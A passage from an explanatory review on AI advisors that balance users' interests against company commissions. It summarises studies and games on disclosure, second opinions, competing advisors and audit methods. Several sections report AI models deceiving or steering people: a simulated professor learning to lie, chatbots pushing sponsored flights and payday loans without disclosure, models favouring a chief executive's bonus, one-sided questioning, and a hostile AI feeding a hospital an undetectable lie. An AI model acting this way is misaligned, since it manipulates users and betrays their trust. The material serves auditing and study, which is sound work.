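The search needs no training, but it calls the language models very often and controls them only through writing style. All the players were language models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge doubts about how well such models represent people.

### Simulated people who never catch on

A fixed decision maker can't learn to distrust the advisor. In the shop example, an advisor trained with a fixed, trusting buyer will recommend all 100 products at any weight below 1/3, because the buyer never stops trusting its recommendations.

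The obvious remedy, letting the decision makers learn too, can fail in the opposite way. Lin and colleagues explain that an untrained advisor's messages are close to random, so a learning decision maker soon starts to ignore them. The advisor then has no influence and gets no useful feedback, so both may fail to improve. Their method accounts for how each message changes the decision maker's action when updating the advisor, and it penalises advice that isn't worth following. Starting from a competent language model makes training easier because its first messages already carry information.

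The advisor may also learn tricks that work only on the models it practised with. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against two GPT models and tested them on a newer GPT model and on Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with unusually large updates, improved by 0.050 on average. But it scored 0.175 higher with the GPT buyer than with Claude, a much wider gap than other versions of the same seller had. Its messages had also deteriorated, and 92% of its turns leaked fragments of code into the text the buyer read. Neither problem was visible in the average. With only one test buyer from each company, we can't tell whether the GPT buyer's similarity to the training models caused the gap, but the gap is a good reason to test on several unrelated models before paying for a trial with people. The trial would still be necessary, since an advisor can lose its lead with real customers, as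 the hotel expert did.

### A clean signal and a noisy one

A sale is easy to record and earns the same reward every time, while the customer's benefit may depend on luck. For example, the hotel with a mean score of 6.66 is a bad choice, and at a weight of 0.5, selling it should earn a joint reward of 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17. But if the designer uses the randomly drawn score instead of the mean, the reward is positive for four of the seven possible draws, including a reward of 1.1 when the score drawn is 9.2. The advisor then needs many games to learn that selling this hotel is a mistake, and it would need many more for a hotel that is only slightly too bad to sell.

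In a simulation, the designer can avoid the lottery by using the mean. Shapira and colleagues did something similar in their version of the game, where the customer gets a point for accepting a good hotel or refusing a bad one. With real users, the mean is often unavailable, so the designer has to average over more people or update the advisor in smaller steps.

Rescaling the two payoffs can make this worse. In the camera shop, naturalness varied less than satisfaction and persuasion success, so the system largely ignored it, although all three had equal weight in the formula. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*, Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation. The new system was more natural in a test with 13 people, but most of them had not taken part in the first test.

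That correction works when the variation in ratings reflects real differences in benefit. But suppose buyers' true benefits have a standard deviation of 1 and careless ratings add random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.24, and dividing by it shrinks every real point of benefit to 0.45. If the sales term keeps its size, a weight of 0.5 on buyers' benefit works like a weight of 0.31. The less accurately the company measures benefit, the more its advisor favors sales, even though nobody decided that it should.

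### Conversations that end too soon

Cheng and You ended each training conversation after one message or a few rounds, and Tabacof and Joglekar ended theirs once a deal was reached, so neither reward could reflect the loss of a customer who never came back. In the hypothetical example with 25 car trips, selfish advice saved the company the most fuel on the first trip but the least over all 25. An advisor trained on single trips would therefore have learned the worst policy over all 25, even for the company.

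Longer games change what an advisor learns. When Li and colleagues had the professor repeatedly face the same employer, who remembered earlier letters, the professor began fairly honestly and then discovered that deception raised its payoff. Heavy deception led the employer to retaliate, and the professor settled at a fairly low rate of lying. Honesty about strong students also rose during the search.

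But training on long episodes takes a lot of resources, and future rewards usually count for less. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Hiraoka and colleagues used, a loss ten turns away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. A company can instead train a separate model to forecast later outcomes and add its forecast to the reward. *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a predictor of long-term outcomes in a system that tunes advertising on a large short-video platform, where the operator has to balance revenue and user experience.

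Such a forecast misses any harm that doesn't change users' later behaviour, so the reward still needs a separate term for what they gained.

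## What the decision maker knows and how that changes the advice

A company that trains an advisor on a joint objective knows how much weight it gave the user's payoff, but the user usually doesn't. The calculations in which a higher weight raised both payoffs assumed she knew it. Without that knowledge, she may refuse good advice or follow bad advice, and the advisor that serves her best has to allow for both mistakes.

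### An honest advisor under suspicion

*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) studies an advisor who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but can't prove it. In the laboratory version, three pots stand in a row, each under a sprinkler, and one holds a seed. The decision maker earns $16 if she waters the right pot, $13 if she is one pot off and $10 if she is two off. There is a 45% chance that the seed is in pot 1, a 35% chance that it is in pot 2 and a 20% chance that it is in pot 3. Sprinkler 1 is on by default, and she can only accept or reject a recommendation to switch.

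One time in three, the recommendation comes from a person who knows where the seed is and earns the same as the decision maker does. Otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends sprinkler 3.

Suppose the human advisor always tells the truth. In 60 typical rounds, the human advisor recommends sprinkler 3 four times and is right each time. The computer recommends it 40 times and is right 8 times, one pot off 14 times and two pots off 18 times. The decision maker sees 44 recommendations for sprinkler 3, and only 12 are right. Accepting them earns her $12.59 on average and keeping sprinkler 1 earns $13.41, so she should refuse.

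A truthful advisor who knows that the seed is in pot 3 therefore leaves both the advisor and the decision maker with $10. Recommending sprinkler 2 gets them $13 each, because the computer never recommends it, so the decision maker has good reason to accept. Ballyk proves that the aligned advisor should in general recommend the best option that the decision maker will accept. By the paper's formula, telling the truth would work here only if the chance that the advisor is human were at least 5 in 9.

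Most of the human advisors did not use this strategy. Ballyk had 136 students play 20 rounds. After each round, the advisors learned how their partner would have answered every recommendation. In an average round, 70% of decision makers accepted sprinkler 2 and refused sprinkler 3. But only 21% of advisors used the best strategy in the first round and 45% in the last. Most of the others simply told the truth.

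The advisors could work out the better strategy and were willing to use it. In an extra round, Ballyk asked the same advisors what they would recommend to someone who refuses sprinkler 3, and 78% gave the best answer. A second group of 130 people occasionally had to predict how decision makers would respond. The share of advisors using the best strategy was 36% to 84% higher in this group, depending on the round. Ballyk concludes that advisors mostly failed to think about the other person's response unless something prompted them to.

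An AI trained on the results of its conversations should be less prone to this mistake, since it earns nothing when the user refuses its recommendation. An AI trained only to state the correct answer would behave like the truthful students.

The middle recommendation doesn't mislead a decision maker who understands the game, because she knows that "sprinkler 2" means pot 2 or pot 3. A real user probably wouldn't know this, and might feel deceived if she learned that the advisor had held back a better option. Ballyk's advisors could send only one number, but a chatbot can name the best option, explain why it suits her, and offer the middle one in case she isn't convinced.

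### Disclosing the commission

*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2025) shows that forcing an advisor to tell the buyer what it earns can leave the buyer with less information about the product. In the model, the advisor commits to a rule for when to reveal a product's value. The buyer knows the rule but not how much the advisor earns on that product.

In a small invented example, each product is worth 0 or 1 to the buyer and pays the advisor a commission of 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally common. If the commissions are hidden from the buyer, the advisor does best to reveal the value of good products that pay 3 and worthless products that pay 1. It stays silent about worthless products that pay 3 and good ones that pay 1. The buyer can't tell these two apart, so she treats both as worth ½. The advisor's silence therefore moves sales from the low-commission products to the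 high-commission ones.

Once the buyer can see the commission, silence no longer confuses the two, and the advisor can't steer. It then reveals values only if that sells more products overall. This depends on how readily she buys a product whose value she doesn't know:

| Chance of buying at an expected value of 0, ½ and 1 | Values revealed, commission hidden | Values revealed, commission disclosed | Advisor's average payoff, hidden | Advisor's average payoff, disclosed |
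|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 60%, 100% | Half | None | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 0%, 40%, 100% | Half | All | 1.15 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a silent advisor sells 60% of its products, while one that reveals every value sells 50%. In the second, the silent advisor sells only 40%. Onuchic proves more generally that an advisor whose commission is disclosed reveals no evidence when demand is concave (as in the first row) and all of it when demand is convex (as in the second). Demand tends to be more convex when the buyer has many alternatives, because she can pass over anything doubtful. Mandatory disclosure of commissions should therefore work best in competitive markets.

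Whether disclosing the advisor's motives can harm the buyer depends on whether the advisor commits in advance to which evidence it will show. If it instead decides case by case whether to show evidence it can't fake, Onuchic finds that disclosing its motives never makes the buyer worse off. For cheap talk, where the advisor's claims can't be verified, Ballyk cites a 2008 paper by Li and Madarász in which not disclosing the advisor's bias is often better for both sides.

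Real people may react less than any of these models predict. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports an experiment in which an informed advisor could gain by misleading a decision maker. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common whether or not the decision maker learned about the advisor's interests. When asked, advisors said they expected no drastic reaction to disclosure and didn't think it made deception more acceptable. This is mildly reassuring, because some earlier studies suggested that advisors who disclose a conflict may deceive more.

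Disclosure can also harm an advisor that deserves trust. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) report six experiments with about 1,766 people, in which advisors gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the damage to the relationship a "disclosure penalty". An AI company that has aligned its advisor would face the same penalty if its users saw only a notice about commissions.

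### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

When an advisor earns a commission, the decision maker at least knows which way the advice is biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a decision maker who can't tell whether an AI wants to help or to harm. For example, a hospital decides which patients to treat. It gains 1 for treating a patient who needs treatment, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. It knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, and can give the AI a further attribute, such as diet, whose relation to that need is unknown. The AI reports how the attribute predicts need, and the hospital treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment.

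The past data limit how far the AI can lie, but not enough to protect the hospital from harmful advice. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need and the AI reports this, so the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and gets −0.6 per patient.

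The hospital's protection is to choose an attribute that singles out fewer people:

| Attribute given to the AI | Worst case | Best case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Singles out just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Splits patients 40/60 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Below 1/3 |

The middle option works because the AI can no longer get the large group treated. That group contains more than 80% of patients, so claiming that at least half of them need treatment would mean that more than 40% of all patients do, which exceeds the known 40%. The last column is the average of the worst and best cases, weighted by the chance of each.

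The main result is that the hospital should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave everyone else in one pool. If 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will tolerate mistreating at most 10%, it should let the AI single out no more than 10%. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each extra patient the AI can affect increases the best-case benefit and the worst-case harm equally. Unless the hospital has set a limit on harm like the one above, it should then trust the AI fully if the AI is more likely to be friendly than hostile, and otherwise give it no information.

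An advisor that earns commissions shares some of the user's interests, so these worst cases are too pessimistic for it. The protection also requires reliable data on how common the need is. A hospital or an employer may have such data, but a person buying one vacuum cleaner usually doesn't.

### A second opinion from a personal AI

An individual can more easily ask another AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how the original advisor reacts. The advisor can predict a chatbot's answer by asking it the same question, but it doesn't know whether the individual will consult the chatbot.

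For example, suppose an expert wants a manager's forecast to be 100, and her own first guess is also 100. Her personal AI would say 80. She gives her guess and the expert's number equal weight, and gives the AI's number twice as much weight as either. If there is an even chance that she asks it, the paper's formula tells the expert to say 108:

- If she doesn't ask the AI, she settles on (100 + 108)/2 = 104.
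- If she does, she settles on (100 + 108 + 2 × 80)/4 = 92.

To get 100, the expert could report 100 if it knew that the decision maker wouldn't ask and 140 if it knew that she would, but no single number works in both cases. The advisor's loss is therefore zero when she is certain to ask or certain not to, and largest in between, in this example when the chance that she asks is two thirds.

The example assumes 100 is right and the personal AI is wrong. If the personal AI is right and the advisor has a selfish target, the same formula makes the advisor slant its number further from the truth. A user who skips the second opinion then gets worse advice because other users ask for second opinions.

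Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people. When participants saw advice from two AIs, they used both and gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. Shifting the advisor's number to offset the other AI's error reduced the average error of the final forecasts but did not eliminate it. In the model, people average the numbers they get without asking why an advisor chose them. If an advisor can explain why 80 is too low, doing so is better than saying 140.

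### Competition between biased advisors

Second opinions are more useful when the advisors are biased in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two AIs, and each one's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 2 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and minus 2 if she prescribes the rival's. Neither AI is aligned with the doctor, but the average of their payoffs equals the patient's benefit.

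Under some conditions, the doctor then does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned advisor. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium she does worse than that.
2. Either AI could switch to telling her everything she needs. She would act on it, and the result would be the same whichever AI had switched.
3. The patient's benefit would rise, and so would the average of the AIs' payoffs. At least one AI would therefore gain by switching, so the supposed equilibrium can't exist.

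The average may use unequal weights and need not match the user's payoff exactly. If the closest match is off by at most ε, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned advisor would give her. The guarantee also holds if she tests all the advisors and then uses only the best one. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users and finds that competition forces advisors to reveal everything when they can tailor their advice to each user.

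The guarantee fails when all the advisors share the same bias. If each shop advisor earns 1 whenever the buyer buys something, any average of their payoffs still favours every sale. The same goes for chatbots that all profit from keeping users online, so the guarantee can fail even in a market with many AI companies.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect AIs can come close to a target that none of them matches. They made 100 versions of a model by rewording one prompt, then compared the versions' scores with a baseline model's ethical judgements and with people's film ratings. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on ethics, and 71% to 75% less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. These tests show that random errors can cancel out, which is easier to achieve than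 cancelling out commercial interests.

Yachbes and Tardos simulated markets of up to six advisors and found that adding a second advisor usually improved the user's result significantly. But their theory assumes that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it says. It also assumes that the companies reach an equilibrium, although the paper cites a proof that computing even one advisor's best response to its rivals can be intractable.

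### A shared objective that leaves the user worse off

Even an advisor that gives all its weight to the user can hurt her if someone else changes their behaviour because she has it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The truth is A or B with equal probability, and neither player knows which. The defender guesses A, guesses B or declines to guess. At the same moment, the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's:

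| Defender | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, a guess is right half the time, so guessing gives the defender an average of (2 − 10)/2 = −4 against L and (4 − 10)/2 = −3 against R. Declining gives her 1 against L and 3 against R, so she declines whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and chooses R, and the defender gets 3.

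In this game, the defender ends up worse off with an AI that knows the truth, can tell her privately and aims only to raise her payoff. In both columns, she gets more from a correct guess than from declining (2 rather than 1, and 4 rather than 3), so the AI always tells her the truth and she always guesses correctly. The attacker knows about the AI and switches to L, which now gives the attacker 1 instead of 0. The defender then gets 2, one point less than without the AI.

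The defender can't solve this by promising to ignore the AI, because once the attacker believed her, she would do better to listen. If the AI could bind itself to silence, she would get her 3 back. The payoffs imply that partial silence would be even better for her. If the AI tells her the truth 49% of the time, at random, and otherwise stays silent, the attacker still prefers R, and she gets 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49 on average.

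Mattsson and colleagues' other example uses public messages that the attacker can verify, and the loss is larger. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without an AI, the attacker launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that knows her type will reveal when she is strong, which deters the attacker and gives her 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives her −10, so she gets −3.5 on average.

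These games show that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. The harm requires another party who knows about the AI and can respond. For example, a shopper may be harmed when she bargains with a seller who knows she has an expert assistant, but not when the price is fixed.

### What to tell users

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a general notice of the advisor's commercial interests will make advice more honest or users more discerning. A designer should instead disclose the commission together with the facts about the product, including any better option that pays no commission. In the commission example, a binding rule to reveal every product's value protects the buyer in both rows of the table but lowers the advisor's payoff to 1.00, so a company would need a reason other than immediate revenue to adopt it.

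Users also need the weight in a form they can understand. With both payoffs in dollars, a weight of 2/3 means that the company will accept a $1 loss for the user only if it gains at least $2. Telling users this helps only if they believe it, and a small increase in trust may not change which advice they accept. In Ballyk's game, the decision maker would still refuse sprinkler 3 if the chance of an aligned advisor rose from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. So someone outside the company must be able to check the claim, and the check must be convincing enough to change what users accept.

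The advisor can suggest a second opinion from a service that earns its money differently, and explain any disagreement instead of exaggerating to offset it. If the advisor negotiates or competes on the user's behalf, the designer should work out how the other side will respond to the advisor's presence. The most useful announcement may then be a binding limit on what the advisor will reveal, and both the user and the other side have to know about it.

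## Testing whether a finished advisor serves both sides

An advisor trained on a joint objective can still fail the people it advises, for example because its simulated buyers were too trusting or because training mismeasured buyers' payoffs. A company or regulator judging the finished advisor therefore needs to test how it changes people's choices and what those choices are worth to them.

### What to measure

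| Measurement | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs compared with silence | Withhold advice from a random group of users | Users do worse with the advisor than without it |
| Both payoffs compared with full disclosure | Give another random group all the facts in plain form | Users get only a small part of what the facts are worth to them |
| Acceptance rate | Count how often users follow the advice | Users follow bad advice as readily as good advice |
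| Results for the worst-off users | Split the results by type of user | One group loses while the average rises |
| Change in advice when the advisor's payoff is switched off | Ask the same questions with and without the commission | The advice moves toward whatever pays more |

The first four measurements require people, or simulated people the reviewer has good reason to trust. The payoff comparisons also require a sound measure of users' payoff. The last measurement requires only the advisor, so a reviewer can easily repeat it thousands of times.

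The method for switching off the payoff depends on how the company built it into the advisor. If the company put the commission in the advisor's instructions, the reviewer can delete it. If the company trained the advisor on sales, deleting an instruction doesn't remove the behavior it learned, so the reviewer needs a second version trained without the commission.

### A small audit with invented numbers

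The figures in this example are invented. An online shop's advisor recommends headphones, and some models pay a higher commission than others. A reviewer randomly assigns 2,000 shoppers to four groups of 500. One shopper in five has never bought headphones. The shopper's payoff is what the headphones turn out to be worth to her minus their price. In the last group, the advisor has no information about the commissions, but the company still earns them.

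| Group | Company's payoff | All shoppers | Experienced shoppers | First-time shoppers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $4.00 | $6.00 | $7.00 | $2.00 | – |
| All the facts in a table | $5.00 | $10.00 | $11.00 | $6.00 | – |
| Advisor | $8.00 | $7.80 | $10.00 | −$1.00 | 70% |
| Advisor with commission off | $5.50 | $9.40 | $10.50 | $5.00 | 68% |

Compared with no advice, the advisor raises the company's payoff by $4.00 and the average shopper's by $1.80. The facts alone would have raised the average shopper's payoff by $4.00, so the advisor delivers 45% of the possible gain. First-time shoppers end up $3.00 worse off than with no advice.

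The commission earns the company $2.50 per shopper and costs the average shopper $1.60. First-time shoppers bear three quarters of that cost. The acceptance rate does not reveal this, since it is slightly higher for the version that serves shoppers worse.

The reviewer also has to allow for chance. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of $10, the average gain of $1.80 is nearly three times its standard error of $0.63. The $3.00 loss for first-time shoppers is less certain, with a standard error of $1.41, because each group contains only 100 of them. Recruiting 400 first-time shoppers per group would halve that error.

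Next, the reviewer asks the advisor 200 saved questions, once with the commission on and once with it off. The recommendation differs in 48 cases. Turning the commission on shifts the recommendation to a model that pays more in 44 of these cases and to one that pays less in 4, a net shift of 40 in 200, or 20 percentage points. Language models often vary their answers at random, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

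This advisor passes if the company only has to leave the average shopper better off than no advice would, but fails if the company has to leave every group better off.

### Commission steering in travel agents

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a paired test of this kind for travel agents built on language models. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the agent and is told to maximise commission. It recommends a travel package and writes a message about it. A second model plays the traveller and reads either that message or a bare template with the price, the commission rate and the extras. It then scores how suitable and how risky the package seems, how trustworthy the message seems and how urgent the decision seems. A fixed formula combines these scores with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveller accepts.

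Across 143 pairs, a traveller played by Qwen2.5-14B accepted 12 packages only after the agent's message and one only after the template. The net effect of 11 in 143, or 7.7 percentage points, is unlikely to be chance. When Llama-3.1-8B played the traveller, it accepted five packages only after the message and none only after the template, an effect of 3.5 points. If the message made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so a test with only five changes can never meet the usual 5% standard. In a larger sample of 270 pairs, all eight changes favoured the message, which meets that standard.

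Liu proposes that a compliance report could quote the main result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would overstate the finding, because the sample includes only travellers who were close to the line between accepting and refusing, and they are the easiest to sway with a message. The test also holds the package fixed, so it would miss an agent that picks an expensive package and describes it modestly.

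The comparison also changes more than the commission, because it sets the agent's messages against a bare template. A friendly message might win more acceptances than a template even if its writer cared only about the traveller. Liu's system can instead instruct the agent to maximise the traveller's welfare, and messages written that way would have made a better comparison. However, the agent refused or hedged in 55.9% of its commission messages, far above the audit's limit of 20%, so a more competent seller might have had a larger effect.

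### Separating the payoff from everything else

Switching a payoff on can also change what counts as good advice. So and Imas (2026) addressed this problem in *Loyalty Capture*, a study of eight models and 5,757 trials. Each model advised a company on an investment decision, such as whether to cut a research programme. The payoff belonged to the advisor's boss, the chief executive, who would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either just above or just below that target. When it was below, a large enough cut would secure the bonus.

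When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget. Models that reported to an outside auditor also recommended cutting a further 4.3%, perhaps because a company that is short of its target may have sound reasons to save. Only the 3.8-point difference between the two groups suggests loyalty to the chief executive, and on its own it is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

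Two further checks strengthen the case. In a follow-up with four of the models, the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The bonus had no detectable effect when the decision was about equipment that did not affect operating income. Someone auditing a shopping advisor could copy both checks by sending the commission to an unrelated company and by including products that all pay the same commission.

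Steering a model's recommendations matters only if people follow them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the rest on average, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

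| Shopping interface | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books high | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that lists them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Asking users would not have revealed the problem. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search engine, and only 22.3% of those who faced the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. However, the experiment found no clear loss to users. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about as many kept it whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. After participants learned of the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. A large change in choices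 does not by itself establish harm, so the reviewer also has to measure payoffs.

### A request that removes most of the steering

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and a comparable one cost $500 to $700. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight, with 100 trials per model for each request:

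| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the table may have contributed little. The request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well alone. In this test the cheapest flight was also the best one for the user. For a choice that depends on more than price, she would have to state her own criteria.

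The same study found no such remedy for harmful products. When a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the open models promoted a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers did not try the table request here, but they argue that it would not help because someone in distress is in no position to compare offers. They counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which also catches warnings. After reading 30 replies, they estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support such a low figure, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

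In a further test with a traveller who had $5,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time at a commission of 1%, 70% at 10% and 71% at 20%. A reviewer who only lowered the commission would have concluded that the sponsor's money had no influence. The rate did vary with the traveller's wealth, rising at a 10% commission from 10% for someone with $500 to 88% for someone with $200,000. An audit should therefore remove the sponsorship altogether and repeat the test with different kinds of users.

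### Advice that only an informed reader can decode

An advisor's numbers may be wrong and still contain everything the decision maker needs. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this with the Crawford–Sobel model, in which the advisor wants the decision maker to choose a number somewhat above the true one. They made 39,569 calls to eight language models, setting this gap, called the bias, to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. In the main test, each prompt gave the true number, the bias and the advisor's payoff, and asked for one short message. They compared the messages with full disclosure, with silence and with the most informative equilibrium, in which the advisor reveals only a range.

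The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, rather than a range. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. At the largest bias, the messages scored 0.82 for informativeness, compared with 0.18 for the equilibrium, on a scale where 0 means a message carries no information and 1 means it identifies the true number. (These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made little difference.

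What this means for the decision maker depends on what she knows. Suppose the true number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, so the advisor says 0.62. The squared losses are then:

| Decision maker | Her choice | Her loss | Advisor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias and subtracts it | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Takes the number literally | 0.62 | 0.0144 | 0 |

The first decision maker can still recover all the information in an exaggerated message, but the second takes the action that is best for the advisor. The benchmark's decision maker resembles the first because it is a statistical program that learns what each message means by seeing many of them. Most users of a commercial advisor are probably closer to the second, so an audit of a real product would have to include them.

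The researchers also told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Using ranges usually raised the models' own losses, because the program could already correct for the simple exaggeration. The benchmark therefore does not show whether these models would be vague when vagueness would reduce their losses.

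### When the measuring tool is wrong

The analysis of those ranges first gave the opposite result. The researchers' program estimated the true value from the first number in each message. This worked for messages such as "0.62", but the program also read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, then put both on the same scale.

At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium ranges to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program reported that the model was using only two ranges and scored its information at 0.17. After the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The program had made a capable strategist look confused, and none of its own checks could have revealed the mistake. The researchers then added a simpler test, which extracts the stated range from the text and compares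 it with the correct one. This test can't make the same kind of error because it doesn't estimate anything.

*Just Ask for a Table* describes similar failures. The researchers used a language model to judge replies, and at first limited its output to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the program recorded as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, but it was 65% when the same judge had enough tokens. In another case, the judge read the advisor's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user.

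Even working judges disagreed on the same 1,000 replies, with three of them putting the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. A reviewer can guard against such errors by reading a sample of raw replies. It also helps to run two fake advisors through the whole procedure, one that always recommends the sponsored product and one that never does, and check that the results are 100% and 0%.

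### True statements that steer

A fact-checker would reject the advisor that says 0.62 when the truth is 0.50, although an informed decision maker loses nothing by it. The more dangerous error is to approve an advisor whose statements are all true but that can still harm the decision maker. In one of their tests, Wu and colleagues had users ask to book a particular flight, and detected no false statement about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's reply. But when models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

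An advisor can steer a shopper by choosing what to ask about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A is better on one feature, pair B is more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The advisor wants to sell B, so it asks whether the shopper cares more about comfort or battery life. A shopper who cares most about A's best feature truthfully answers "comfort", and a neutral recommendation program then offers her B.

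In 40 simulated cases, one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. They left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A language model judged 20 of the conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It flagged the problem only when asked separately whether the question had covered the real trade-off. The advisor had explicit instructions to ask one-sided questions, and a milder instruction that mentioned the platform's interest changed no choices. Li's test therefore shows that a truthfulness check can miss one-sided questions, but it doesn't show how shopping assistants usually behave.

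Companies commonly test for one-sidedness by asking a model to argue each side of a disputed question, but this can also miss a lean in the model's advice. The six models in *Advising or Convincing?* could argue either side equally well on request. When a user instead asked for help thinking a question through, the replies leaned toward the model's own view to very different degrees. Of the replies that argued against the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had a view.

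Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, prove how much one player can influence another using only true statements. In their games, players A and B take turns choosing between two options. A judges each option by the worst result that could still follow. B knows this and may truthfully disclose some of its own later moves, which it must then make.

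In the simplest game, A goes left or right and B then picks one of two outcomes:

| A's move | B's options | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | First | 0 | Less than 3 |
| Left | Second | 2 | 3 |
| Right | First | 1 | Less than 2 |
| Right | Second | 3 | 2 |

1. Without any disclosure, the worst result is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so A goes right. B picks the second option there, and the payoffs are 3 for A and 2 for B.
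2. Now B discloses that it will pick the second option if A goes left. This is true, and it is what B would have done anyway.
3. The worst result on the left is now 2, which beats 1 on the right. A goes left, and the payoffs are 2 for A and 3 for B.

The disclosure raises A's *guaranteed* payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers the payoff A actually gets from 3 to 2, even though what A learned is true and A used it consistently. B gains the point that A loses.

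For longer games, Artemov and Prud'homme call an outcome *inducible* if A would follow the path to it at every step once A knows B's moves along that path. They prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most one disclosure for each of its own moves. If A and B each make ten moves, with two options per move, the game has 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible endings, but B needs at most ten disclosures.

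The proof is short because the definition of "inducible" already contains much of the argument, and B can't reach every outcome. In one example with two moves each, only 4 of the 16 outcomes are inducible. The result also depends on A's caution. If A had known B's payoffs and expected B to pursue them, A would have foreseen the 3 on the right and ignored the disclosure.

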